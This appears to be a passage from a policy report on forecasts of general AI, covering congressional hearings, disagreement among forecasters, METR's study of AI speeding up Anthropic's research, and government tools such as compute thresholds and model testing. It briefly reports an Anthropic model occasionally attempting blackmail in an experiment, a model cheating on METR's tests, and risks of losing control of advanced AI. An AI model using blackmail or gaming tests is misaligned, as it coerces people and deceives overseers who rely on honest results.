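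The insiders who testified in 2024 spoke about what the companies intended. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that the public did not realise that leading companies were treating general AI as "an entirely serious goal". This claim, unlike a predicted date, could be checked immediately, because several of the companies had published the goal. Josh Hawley thought such witnesses had less of a vested interest than company executives in presenting an optimistic view.

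By June 2025, some members assumed that very advanced AI was coming and asked which country would get it first. Ritchie Torres said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century, and asked Clark whether the Manhattan Project was the right comparison. Clark thought the comparison fit only partly, because private companies were building AI, but he agreed that the energy and computing power should be in the United States. Zach Nunn called AI the Manhattan Project of his generation.

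Witnesses had already named China, South Korea and Canada as competitors in 2016, but they were more willing to share AI than later witnesses, who expected it to become more powerful. According to The Register, Brockman wanted the United States to compete on applications and keep its research open, and he said the biggest risk was losing that openness. Beall, a former Pentagon official, urged Congress in 2025 to face "the open source issue", by which he meant deciding when a model becomes too dangerous to publish. He also wanted tighter limits on China's access to American chips.

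Beall tried to separate two races that members kept combining. One was the contest with China for economic and military advantage. The other was the race to superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because any country that built such a system might lose control of it. If he is right about the second race, beating China would not be enough. Clark made a similar point when he called winning "necessary, but not sufficient".

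Nathaniel Moran said he understood that AI would soon be able to do its own research and development, and asked how the United States could use this ability while keeping it from China. Clark answered that nobody would want a successor designed by an AI that very occasionally tries blackmail, referring to an experiment with Anthropic's own model. Beall called automating AI research and development the "very clear red line" where the danger starts. Moran agreed, then repeated that the country had to win the race.

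Peter Wildeford, a commentator quoted by the blogger thezvi, called this hearing the "most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". But thezvi thought Clark had repeatedly pulled back from telling members how serious the situation was. A company that fears regulation or public alarm has reasons to play things down, although people more often suspect AI companies of exaggerating to attract investors. A legislator can't tell from a predicted date alone which of these motives, if either, shaped it.

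The members who asked about control also got few answers. Beall had just started to explain superintelligence to Moulton when their time ran out. Tokuda asked whether any country's loss of control could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. She had already used her five minutes on budget cuts and power grids, so she asked the witnesses to reply in writing.

At the roundtable in April 2026, Eli Crane asked whether anyone on the panel felt that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". In the published account, no member asked for a date, though Maxwell Frost, the senior Democrat there, doubted that Congress would pass sensible safeguards and imagined "the house is on fire" in ten years. Seven months earlier, Mace had opened her hearing by saying that experts disagreed on whether general AI was a few years away, decades away or possible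 at all.

Some of the most recent advice will be impossible to check. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported beforehand that Senator Sanders had arranged an hour-long private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September 2026. The speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has become a prominent critic of the field's direction; Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. No AI company was on the list. Senators may speak more frankly in private and admit what they don't understand, but there is no public transcript to show whether Hinton gave them a date.

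## Why do expert forecasts differ by decades?

An official who asks several experts when general AI will arrive may hear 2028 from one and 2050 from another. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked this question of its standing panel, which includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events). The median expert answered 2050, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A few weeks earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

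Two newer forecasts give even earlier dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo is a co-author. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted "AGI 2027" in October, as Lee (2026) recounts in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The table also includes Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, and AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers.

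| Forecaster | Event | Year |
|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report, October 2026, in Lee | AGI, with no definition | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human team without AI | Probably 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026, in AI Futures Project | Automated coder: a company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Mid-2028 |
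| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a set list of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general" AI system, with harder tests that include robotics | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, latest survey | Machines outperform people at every task | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey, in Sarma and colleagues | Same event | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at up to five times the human cost | 2047, if before 2100 |
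| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | Same event | 2050, if before 2100 |

The panel's estimate of 2050 is easy to misread because it is conditional. Members first estimated the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80 per cent. They then gave the year they would expect this to happen if it happened at all. Someone who gave both median answers would put the chance at only 40 per cent by 2050 and would not reach 50 per cent until the late 2050s. That person would also see about a 20 per cent chance by 2039, which is high enough to matter to a government.

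### How much the definition explains

The wording of a question can change the answer by more than the gap between 2028 and 2050. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the point when every occupation could be fully automated. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date partly by the time it takes to put AI to use. But the survey asked when occupations would become automatable, not when employers would automate them. Jobs are made up of tasks, so once machines were better at every task, every occupation should become automatable with little delay. The 69-year gap probably reflects how the researchers responded to the wording more than what they expect AI to do.

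Definitions also explain why the automated coder comes early, since software engineering is only one occupation. But they don't explain all of the disagreement. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They define this as AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, a higher standard of performance than the panel's AGI. The panel's median answers imply only about a 20 per cent chance by 2039.

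The panel's definition also requires that the system be on sale, that its running cost stay under a ceiling, and that most of the panel agree it qualifies. These conditions might add a few years but are unlikely to add decades. The panel also answered six months before Lifland and colleagues, so some members may have changed their minds since. Most of the difference still looks like a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Sarma and colleagues likewise found that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

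### What each method can show

A survey shows what people close to the technology believe, and repeating it shows how their beliefs change. It can't show whether they are good at predicting general AI, because general AI hasn't arrived yet to check their forecasts against. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of past predictions, based on limited data, which found that forecasters tend to put general AI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they make the forecast. All the survey medians in the table fall in that range, counting from when respondents answered. These forecasts could still be right, but respondents might have given similar answers whatever the state of the technology.

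Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus react faster to news and have a good record on short-term questions. But they need questions with checkable answers, so they use a list of tests in place of general AI. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes their dates too early, because a narrow set of tests is easier to pass than general AI is to achieve. The median forecast on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

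Forecasts based on computing power have also changed a lot. Cotra's brain-based model gave a median of around 2050 when she published it in 2020. Later analyses used the same kind of model with newer trends and got about 2030, 20 years earlier. Estimates of the brain's computing power are so uncertain that they could move the date by decades again.

Extending a trend relies on measurements instead of opinions, but it can't predict a breakthrough or a sudden halt. Lifland and colleagues used five simple methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, with results from July 2027 to mid-2028. One method extended Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does, and another extended its employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. The team's full model, limited to runs that matched the latest evidence, gave February 2027. The choice of method therefore moved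 the date by about a year and a half, even though the event and most of the evidence were the same. Surveys and trend lines differ by much more, largely because not everyone surveyed expects recent trends to continue.

A precise question narrows the disagreement but doesn't remove it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Individual experts are also unsure of their answers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that this uncertainty accounted for about half of the variation in experts' forecasts across all the panel's questions, and disagreement between experts for the other half. An official who hears a single year from an expert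 should therefore ask for the range around it.

### Whether AI research by AI compounds

If AI helps researchers build a better AI, the better one may help them build its successor sooner. Forecasters who expect this cycle to keep speeding up give early dates. Others expect it to run into limits that AI can't easily remove, such as a shortage of data, new ideas or chips for experiments.

Disagreement about how much AI will speed up AI research could account for much of the gap between 2028 and 2050. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing only the setting for how sharply growth speeds up can move the forecast for an automated coder from one year to the other. That setting covers acceleration from any cause, so AI's own contribution may explain less of the gap. METR (2025) noted that even as measurements of AI's research abilities improved, people still disagreed about what would follow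 from them, and it began a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute to find out where they disagreed.

The best new evidence comes from METR's report of 5 November 2026, which followed 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and staff. Scores on Anthropic's own index of test results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI itself had caused about 80 per cent of it, equivalent to a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone.

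This surprised even people who already expected general AI soon. In August, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent. At the time, Kokotajlo put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50 per cent. After the METR report, he and all his co-authors thought one would probably arrive in 2027. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

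Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the evidence has serious limits. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so the public has to rely on METR's judgment. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

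A doubling of speed also doesn't prove that progress compounds. If AI made research twice as fast and the pace then held steady, general AI would come sooner, but progress wouldn't keep accelerating. METR found that AI's contribution was growing, which fits compounding, though people still directed the research. It saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation.

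Experts outside the companies may also be working from older information. The blogger TheZvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration shows clearly only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Someone looking only at public models could reasonably conclude that the pace had not changed apart from one jump.

### From a demonstration to wide use

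Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a company first has an AI with some ability, when people use it widely, and when it visibly changes the economy. A computer scientist who predicts general AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Productivity gains came two to four decades after American factories adopted electricity. A delay that long would explain the whole difference between a forecast of 2028 and one of 2050.

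AI may spread faster than electricity did. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a more capable system might help organisations adopt it. But signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a hospital around one. Todd wrote in October in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that, as he and most other forecasters had expected, AI had not yet had large effects on economic output or employment.

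Slow adoption explains less of the disagreement among the forecasts in the table, because none of them requires AI to be widely used. The panel's definition of AGI requires a system to be on sale within a price limit, but doesn't require anyone to buy it. Slow adoption is more useful to officials as an explanation for differences between forecasts of growth and unemployment, where it matters a great deal.

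### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasters have often expected AI to do worse on tests than it did.

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| From a 2022 forecasting tournament: a 2.3 per cent chance (superforecasters) or 8.6 per cent (experts) of gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | AI systems achieved it in July 2025 |
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054 | OpenAI claimed one in September 2026; formal validation may take years |
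| Todd, August 2025: 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| Panel experts, spring 2026: by the end of the year, the best model has an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours | A model reached 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May |

The olympiad figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), and Todd reports the survey result on mathematics.

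Todd attributes his errors to not fully appreciating that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test can be as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20. A model that doubles its score at regular intervals seems to make little progress at first, then passes most of the test within a few doublings.

These mistakes are a good reason to suspect that the panel's forecast of 2050 is too late. They don't show by how much, because doing well on a test is not the same as being general AI, and forecasters did better on the economy. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, and he has argued for short timelines himself.

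Some well-known predictions have instead been too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website that tracks the most prominent claims, rates four of the five it has settled as misses. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of code by then. Todd judges company leaders more kindly, because he thinks anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. The two verdicts differ partly because the ledger scores an event that comes late as a miss. For a legislator deciding whether to act this year, a delay of several months may matter little.

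Some forecast dates have moved later and then back again. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo and others, describes AI taking over AI research in 2027. Its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, according to co-author Eli Lifland in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). By late 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his estimate for AGI to around 2030. In February 2026 the team judged that events had moved at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). In April Kokotajlo moved his dates for the automated coder earlier, in August the team's timelines shortened slightly, and the November forecast returned to 2027, though for a differently defined milestone.

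Forecasters should revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, but an agency that kept a plan tied to Kokotajlo's latest date would have rewritten the plan several times in little more than a year.

### Do short timelines serve the people who give them?

AI companies have an obvious reason to say that general AI is near, because the prospect attracts investment. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) uses the term "deep hype" for promises of a transformed civilisation that are too distant and vague for anyone to check. He argues that these promises attract money and attention for longer than ordinary hype would, and that they help companies present regulation as obsolete and themselves as the right people to guide the technology.

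Sarma and colleagues are partly persuasive. They point out that the companies spending the most on AI often make the boldest claims about timing, so their spending doesn't independently confirm their forecasts. Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and a finding that Anthropic's research had doubled in speed could please investors. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that METR had been free to reach its own conclusions and that the company had cut material partly to avoid giving rivals a roadmap. Both statements may be true, but outsiders can't check whether the cut material supports the findings.

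The usual reply is that people with no stake in the companies also give short timelines. Kokotajlo left OpenAI and runs a nonprofit, and he and his co-authors want the industry to pause, which is unlikely to help a company sell shares. This is good evidence that short timelines are more than a sales pitch. But former employees may share assumptions with their old colleagues, and a group that warns about general AI gets more attention if people think it is near. Most superforecasters have no product to sell either, and their median forecast is 2047, so independent people disagree by about 20 years. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the warnings from the heads of AI companies.

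The accusation of deep hype also fits some forecasts better than others. It suits a promise that AI will someday transform civilisation, because the promise sets no date by which it could be proved wrong. It suits a defined forecast for 2027 much less well, since that could be proved wrong within 14 months. A forecast of "AGI 2027" without a definition falls in between, because the forecaster can decide afterwards what counts as AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves studied what industry leaders say and why it is useful to them, not whether their forecasts come true.

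### What an official can check

A forecast's definition should specify what the AI must do, which humans it must match, and whether physical work, cost and availability count. A non-expert can check for these details in a few minutes. The State of AI Report's forecast does not include them all.

The official should then ask who will decide whether the event has happened. Metaculus has published tests for deciding this. The panel's AGI question depends on what most panel members will think, which is at least observable, although such questions are easy to misreport. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report after readers objected to how it had presented a question of this type. Whether the automated coder or the superhuman AI researcher has arrived depends on what a company would prefer in a situation it may never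 face, so outsiders would struggle to confirm either.

A track record is most useful when it consists of dated, specific forecasts, including the failures. The State of AI Report sets a good example by grading its previous ten predictions (two right, five partly right and three wrong) and requiring a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. A forecaster's interests are harder to weigh, but an official can find out who pays the forecaster, what the forecaster is selling or campaigning for, and whether a company could edit the evidence. The same questions apply to someone who gives a late date and opposes regulation.

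These checks won't produce a single correct year. Sarma and colleagues consider the general shift towards earlier dates a strong signal and any specific year a weak one. They advise officials to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, as defence planners do with wars that may never happen. They disclose that language models drafted most of their text, and say that people directed the work and checked every citation.

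Some decisions depend less on when general AI arrives. Governments can hire technical staff and learn to test AI systems now, because both would be useful whether it arrives in 2028 or 2050. Safety rules should respond to what a system can do in the laboratory, since a dangerous ability matters before anyone sells the system. Help for displaced workers can wait for visible effects on employment, but the programmes that deliver it take years to build. Preparing for early dates also has drawbacks, which Sarma and colleagues take seriously. Badly designed rules could burden small firms and discourage useful research, and nobody can count the inventions that people don't attempt as a result.

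Sarma and colleagues suggest multiweek software projects as one trigger for revising plans, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research as another. They warn against making the response automatic, because AI has already passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable without much change in policy. Companies also hold the figures for the second trigger, so a government that wanted to use it would first need the right to see the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

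## How do governments reach their own estimates?

Few governments have put a date on general AI in an official document. The White House came close in 2016, when it judged general AI to be at least decades away. In 2025 the president of the European Commission gave a much earlier date for a vaguer milestone, and scientists asked her to withdraw it. Most official bodies now avoid dates and instead set rules for models above a certain size, test existing models, or plan for several rates of progress.

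### The White House in 2016: at least decades

The Obama administration released *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on 12 October 2016, the day before a White House technology conference, according to Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016). A committee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, wrote the report. The White House had held four workshops and asked the public for written evidence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, reproduces long extracts from the report and the evidence in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

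The committee defined general AI as a "notional future" system at least as advanced as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks". The FUTURE of AI Act bill used very similar words fourteen months later.

The committee expected general AI to take at least decades, for two reasons. Researchers had tried for decades to reach it by extending narrow systems and had made little headway, and the consensus among private-sector experts was that it was at least decades away. A summary in the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* calls human-level general intelligence "very unlikely" in the next 20 years, that is, before late 2036.

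This estimate was better documented than the GAO's in 2018, which came from unnamed "observers". Two professional associations of AI researchers had sent evidence supporting it. One wrote that most researchers were sceptical about superintelligent AI, and the other that it was decades away and might never come. But superintelligence is a higher bar than general AI, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.

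The report also cites a survey that is hard to reconcile with the consensus. Half of the AI researchers who responded thought human-level general AI was at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. If one of them also thought it "very unlikely" before late 2036, and meant a 10 per cent chance, that person would have to put a 40 per cent chance on it arriving between then and 2040. Many of the respondents must have thought an earlier arrival more likely than the committee did. The committee called the survey's predictions highly uncertain and recommended repeating such surveys to see how opinion changed.

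### How the White House got from a date to a policy

The committee concluded that worries about superintelligent general AI should have "little impact on current policy". It argued that, whether or not the worries were justified, the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term: deal with the security, privacy and safety problems AI was already causing, and fund research on longer-term ones.

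This argument works for some measures, since security engineers are useful whenever general AI arrives. But only a government that expects general AI soon has a strong reason to make companies report their largest training runs now, or to start negotiating limits with other countries. The committee could treat such measures as unnecessary because it had already decided that general AI was far off, so its policy depended on the date more than the argument suggests.

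President Obama reasoned similarly in an interview that MIRI quotes. He had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats, but he also thought it somewhat prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching. If it was three or five decades away, he said, "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and figure it out.

The committee had asked researchers what such benchmarks might be, and their answers remain more useful than the date. Some proposed watching for success at broader, less structured tasks, such as a robot cleaning a house as well as a person does. Others would look for a single method that could do work previously requiring several. A third group named specific technical problems, most often transfer learning. Jaime Carbonell illustrated transfer learning for Congress in 2018 with the example of a car driver switching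 to a truck.

General-purpose language models have since made large advances on the last two. One network design now handles text, code and images, and a single model can do tasks that nobody trained it for. But no robot yet cleans a house as well as a person. An official who had kept this list would have noticed in the early 2020s that the grounds for "at least decades" were weakening, without having to decide which forecasters to trust.

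### The House of Lords in 2018 and 2024

The House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the UK Parliament, appointed a committee on AI in June 2017. Its members spent nine months on the inquiry, considered hundreds of written submissions and had one training session on building neural networks, as one of them recounts in SCL's *AI*. They also visited DeepMind.

The House of Lords' *AI in the UK* (2018) gives no date for general AI. It calls many hopes and fears about AI "out of kilter with reality". It discusses superintelligent machines but calls the real opportunities and risks "far more mundane, yet still pressing". None of its nine chapters is devoted to general AI, and its longest discussions concern data, jobs, healthcare and the law.

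The committee recommended no AI-specific law at that stage. It wanted existing regulators to handle AI in their own sectors, and it proposed five ethical principles that could form the basis of a later law. It also asked the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, to clarify who is liable when an AI system causes harm. These recommendations make sense for the AI of 2018 and would have been useful even if general AI had been close. The committee's judgment that fears of superintelligence were unreasonable is harder to assess, because the committee doesn't explain in the summary how far away superintelligence would have to be for that to be true.

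The committee also called for a global summit on norms for AI. The UK held one at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but it focused mainly on the most advanced models, including the risk of losing control of them.

A different Lords committee thought the government had by then moved too far in that direction. In its 2024 report on large language models, it criticised the government for focusing too much on a narrow view of AI safety, according to ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'*. Computing's *House of Lords report on AI urges more positive vision for LLMs* reports that the committee wanted more attention to copyright infringement and misinformation and less to hypothetical threats to human existence. The committee feared that Britain would miss an AI "goldrush".

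Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat peer, told the House that the same committee had declared the country on the brink of "epoch-defining changes" comparable to the invention of the internet (Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024)). Expecting enormous change from AI is consistent with thinking that human extinction should not dominate policy. But a government that followed this advice would need some way to notice if the more distant dangers came closer.

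### "Next year": the dispute in Brussels

In a May 2025 speech on the EU's next long-term budget, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that when officials negotiated the current budget, they thought AI would only "approach human reasoning around 2050". She said they now expected it "already next year" (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*).

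She used the two dates to argue that the EU should keep more money free, because nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget. The EU had committed 90 per cent of its budget from the start, and its flexible funds amounted to less than 4 per cent. Her argument does not depend on the claim about 2026. If forecasts can move by decades within five years, that alone is a reason not to commit nearly everything in advance.

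Kris Shrishak, a researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, asked the Commission for the documents behind the claim. He writes in EUobserver's *Von der Leyen caught in AI hype trap* that the answer took more than four months and came only after the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, intervened. The Commission cited essays and books by the heads of technology companies. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reports that the Commission had relied on Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

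On 10 November 2025, 73 scientists asked von der Leyen in a letter to withdraw the statement (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). A week later, the letter had more than 200 signatories (Shrishak and Birhane, *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, 2025). The scientists called the executives' claims marketing "rather than empirical evidence and formal proof", according to an extract quoted in a Czech blog post (peberanek, *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025).

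The Commission replied that it was not predicting human-level AI the next year. A spokesperson said that progress was "moving faster than older forecasts suggested" and that responsible planning means preparing for different scenarios (RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). This position is sensible and fits the purpose of the speech, but it is much weaker than von der Leyen's statement that "we expect" something to happen in a particular year.

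The scientists were right about the sources. The three executives all profit from the belief that AI will soon become far more capable, and the Commission showed no sign of having checked their claims against anyone else's. By May 2025 it could have used independent evidence, since METR had published its first time horizons and surveys showed AI researchers expecting human-level AI sooner than before. Either would have supported the claim that progress was beating older forecasts. The surveys would not have supported "next year", because their median dates for human-level AI were still around the 2040s.

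The letter's demand for "formal proof" was less reasonable, because nobody can prove a forecast. And although a financial interest is a reason to check a claim, it isn't evidence that the claim is false.

Both sides were arguing about an event that nobody had defined. "Human reasoning" could mean solving hard mathematics problems, which AI systems did very well by 2026, or dealing sensibly with an unfamiliar situation at work, which is much harder to test. "Approaching" it is vaguer still. The 2050 date may refer to a different event, since forecasts from around 2020 that gave that year were mostly about AI able to transform the economy or do most human work. If so, some of the 24-year change came from comparing forecasts of different events. MLex's summary of the letter then made the claim firmer, saying von der Leyen had said that AI would "reach human-level reasoning".

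How much policy rested on her claim is also unclear. Shrishak and Birhane point to the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission expects the next generation of models to bring "a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also list commitments including about €7 million over three years for an internal chatbot and a plan to triple data centre capacity. The chatbot could be good or bad value however near general AI is. The need for the data centres depends on demand for computing, which might grow a great deal without general AI.

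Von der Leyen cited company chiefs again in her annual speech to the European Parliament on 16 September 2026, this time without naming them or giving a date. She said they had told the EU that it was "time to slow down on the self-recursive models", meaning models that help build better versions of themselves (Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026)). She argued that "if the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too" (Eunews' *AI and climate* (2026)).

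Her evidence was better than in 2025. Companies have less to gain from calling their products dangerous than brilliant, although a company in the lead might welcome a slowdown that keeps its rivals behind. She also cited events such as the Hugging Face break-in, but these are weak evidence of how soon AI will be able to improve itself.

### Compute thresholds

A law can avoid forecasts by attaching duties to models that already exist. The EU's AI Act does this by setting a threshold for training compute. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

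For a language model, a developer can estimate the figure before training starts:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU's threshold. Doubling the text would raise the total to 1.2 × 10^25, just above the threshold.

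American measures have used a threshold ten times as high. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also uses 10^26. Developers of models above that threshold must publish their safety plans if they have large revenues.

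The table compares four models with both thresholds. The figure for DeepSeek-V3 comes from applying the formula to numbers its Chinese developer published, and the other three are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Training compute | EU threshold (10^25) | US threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | Below | Below |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
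| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Above | Above |

Legislators set the two compute thresholds to cover the strongest models of the time and the next generation, not to mark the arrival of general AI. Compute is a convenient proxy for ability because developers know it early and can measure it without testing the model. The thresholds also exempt small firms, which can't afford training runs of this size.

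Training compute can be a poor guide to a model's ability. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about a third of the compute in the EU's threshold, yet in January 2025 DeepSeek turned it into R1, which came close to OpenAI's best public model on several reasoning tests. Better algorithms let developers get more ability from the same compute. A small model can also learn from a larger one's answers, and some models improve when they use more compute on each question after training. A threshold that counts only the original training run misses much of this improvement.

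Growth creates the opposite problem, because a fixed threshold that covered only a few exceptional models when lawmakers chose it will soon cover many ordinary ones. Epoch AI estimates a fivefold increase each year, and at that rate leading developers cross the tenfold gap between the two thresholds in about 17 months.

The AI Act has ways to correct both problems. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the compute threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on its test results or number of users, and can change the threshold without new legislation. The threshold therefore works as a first filter, but officials need to understand the models well enough to overrule it.

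The European Commission has been hiring people to do this. Its vice-president Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Commission's AI Office employs more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds. According to McNeil (2026), the Commission responded to growing AI risks in July 2026 with a further team of 38 (*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*).

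### Testing what models can do

The UK government relies mainly on testing. Its AI Security Institute examines leading models, often before release, for abilities such as finding security flaws or helping to make biological weapons. It also tries to get around the models' safeguards.

Ministers point to the institute when peers ask about superintelligence. The government gave no date when it answered a question from Lord Hunt of Kings Heath on 26 January 2026. It said people still debated how to define superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it, and that the institute would help identify "pathways towards any kind of superintelligence" (Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)).

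Three days later, in a debate Lord Hunt had initiated, a peer read out a passage from the institute's December 2025 report. It describes a worst case of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems", according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes the official record. The passage gives no probability or date, so a peer could use it to show that the government's own experts take the danger seriously, but not that they expect it soon.

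The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, the agency Greg Brockman suggested for such work in 2018. In September 2025 it tested DeepSeek's models and found them behind American ones on performance and security. This is useful to members of Congress who want to know whether China is catching up, but it doesn't measure how far either country is from general AI.

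Government testers can examine models that the public can't, and they don't have to take a company's word for the results. But they depend largely on companies agreeing to give them access, and they face the same problems METR had in 2026, when it ran short of hard tasks and found a model cheating. A test also measures a model only at the time of the test, so officials who want a forecast need a series of results and a reason to believe the trend will continue.

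In June 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its AI Capability Indicators, an attempt to measure how broad AI's abilities are. It rates AI on nine scales, including language, problem solving, social interaction, vision and the handling of physical objects. Each scale runs from 1 to 5, with 5 matching the full range of human ability in that area. The OECD rated the systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale.

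These ratings show ministers that AI can be fluent in language without being dexterous, and the scales fit well with definitions of general AI that require breadth. However, the step from level 4 to level 5 may be much harder than the step from 2 to 3, so a rating of 3 doesn't mean that AI is three-fifths of the way to level 5. The ratings were also more than six months old when the OECD published them.

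### Planning for several rates of progress

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out on 3 February 2026. Lord Tarassenko told the Lords that day that Yoshua Bengio had chaired it, with guidance from 100 experts from 30 countries (Parallel Parliament (2026)). The experts did not agree on a date for general AI. They thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its recent pace, or speed up sharply if AI began to accelerate AI research.

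Even a range this wide helps officials find out which policies would fail. If progress levels off, for example, a compute threshold of 10^25 may work for years with small adjustments. If progress continues at the recent pace, the threshold will cover a growing number of ordinary models, and the Commission will have to raise it. If AI starts to improve algorithms quickly, dangerous abilities could appear in models far below the threshold, and raising it would make matters worse. A government that wants to be ready for all three needs a threshold it can change quickly and testers who also examine smaller models.

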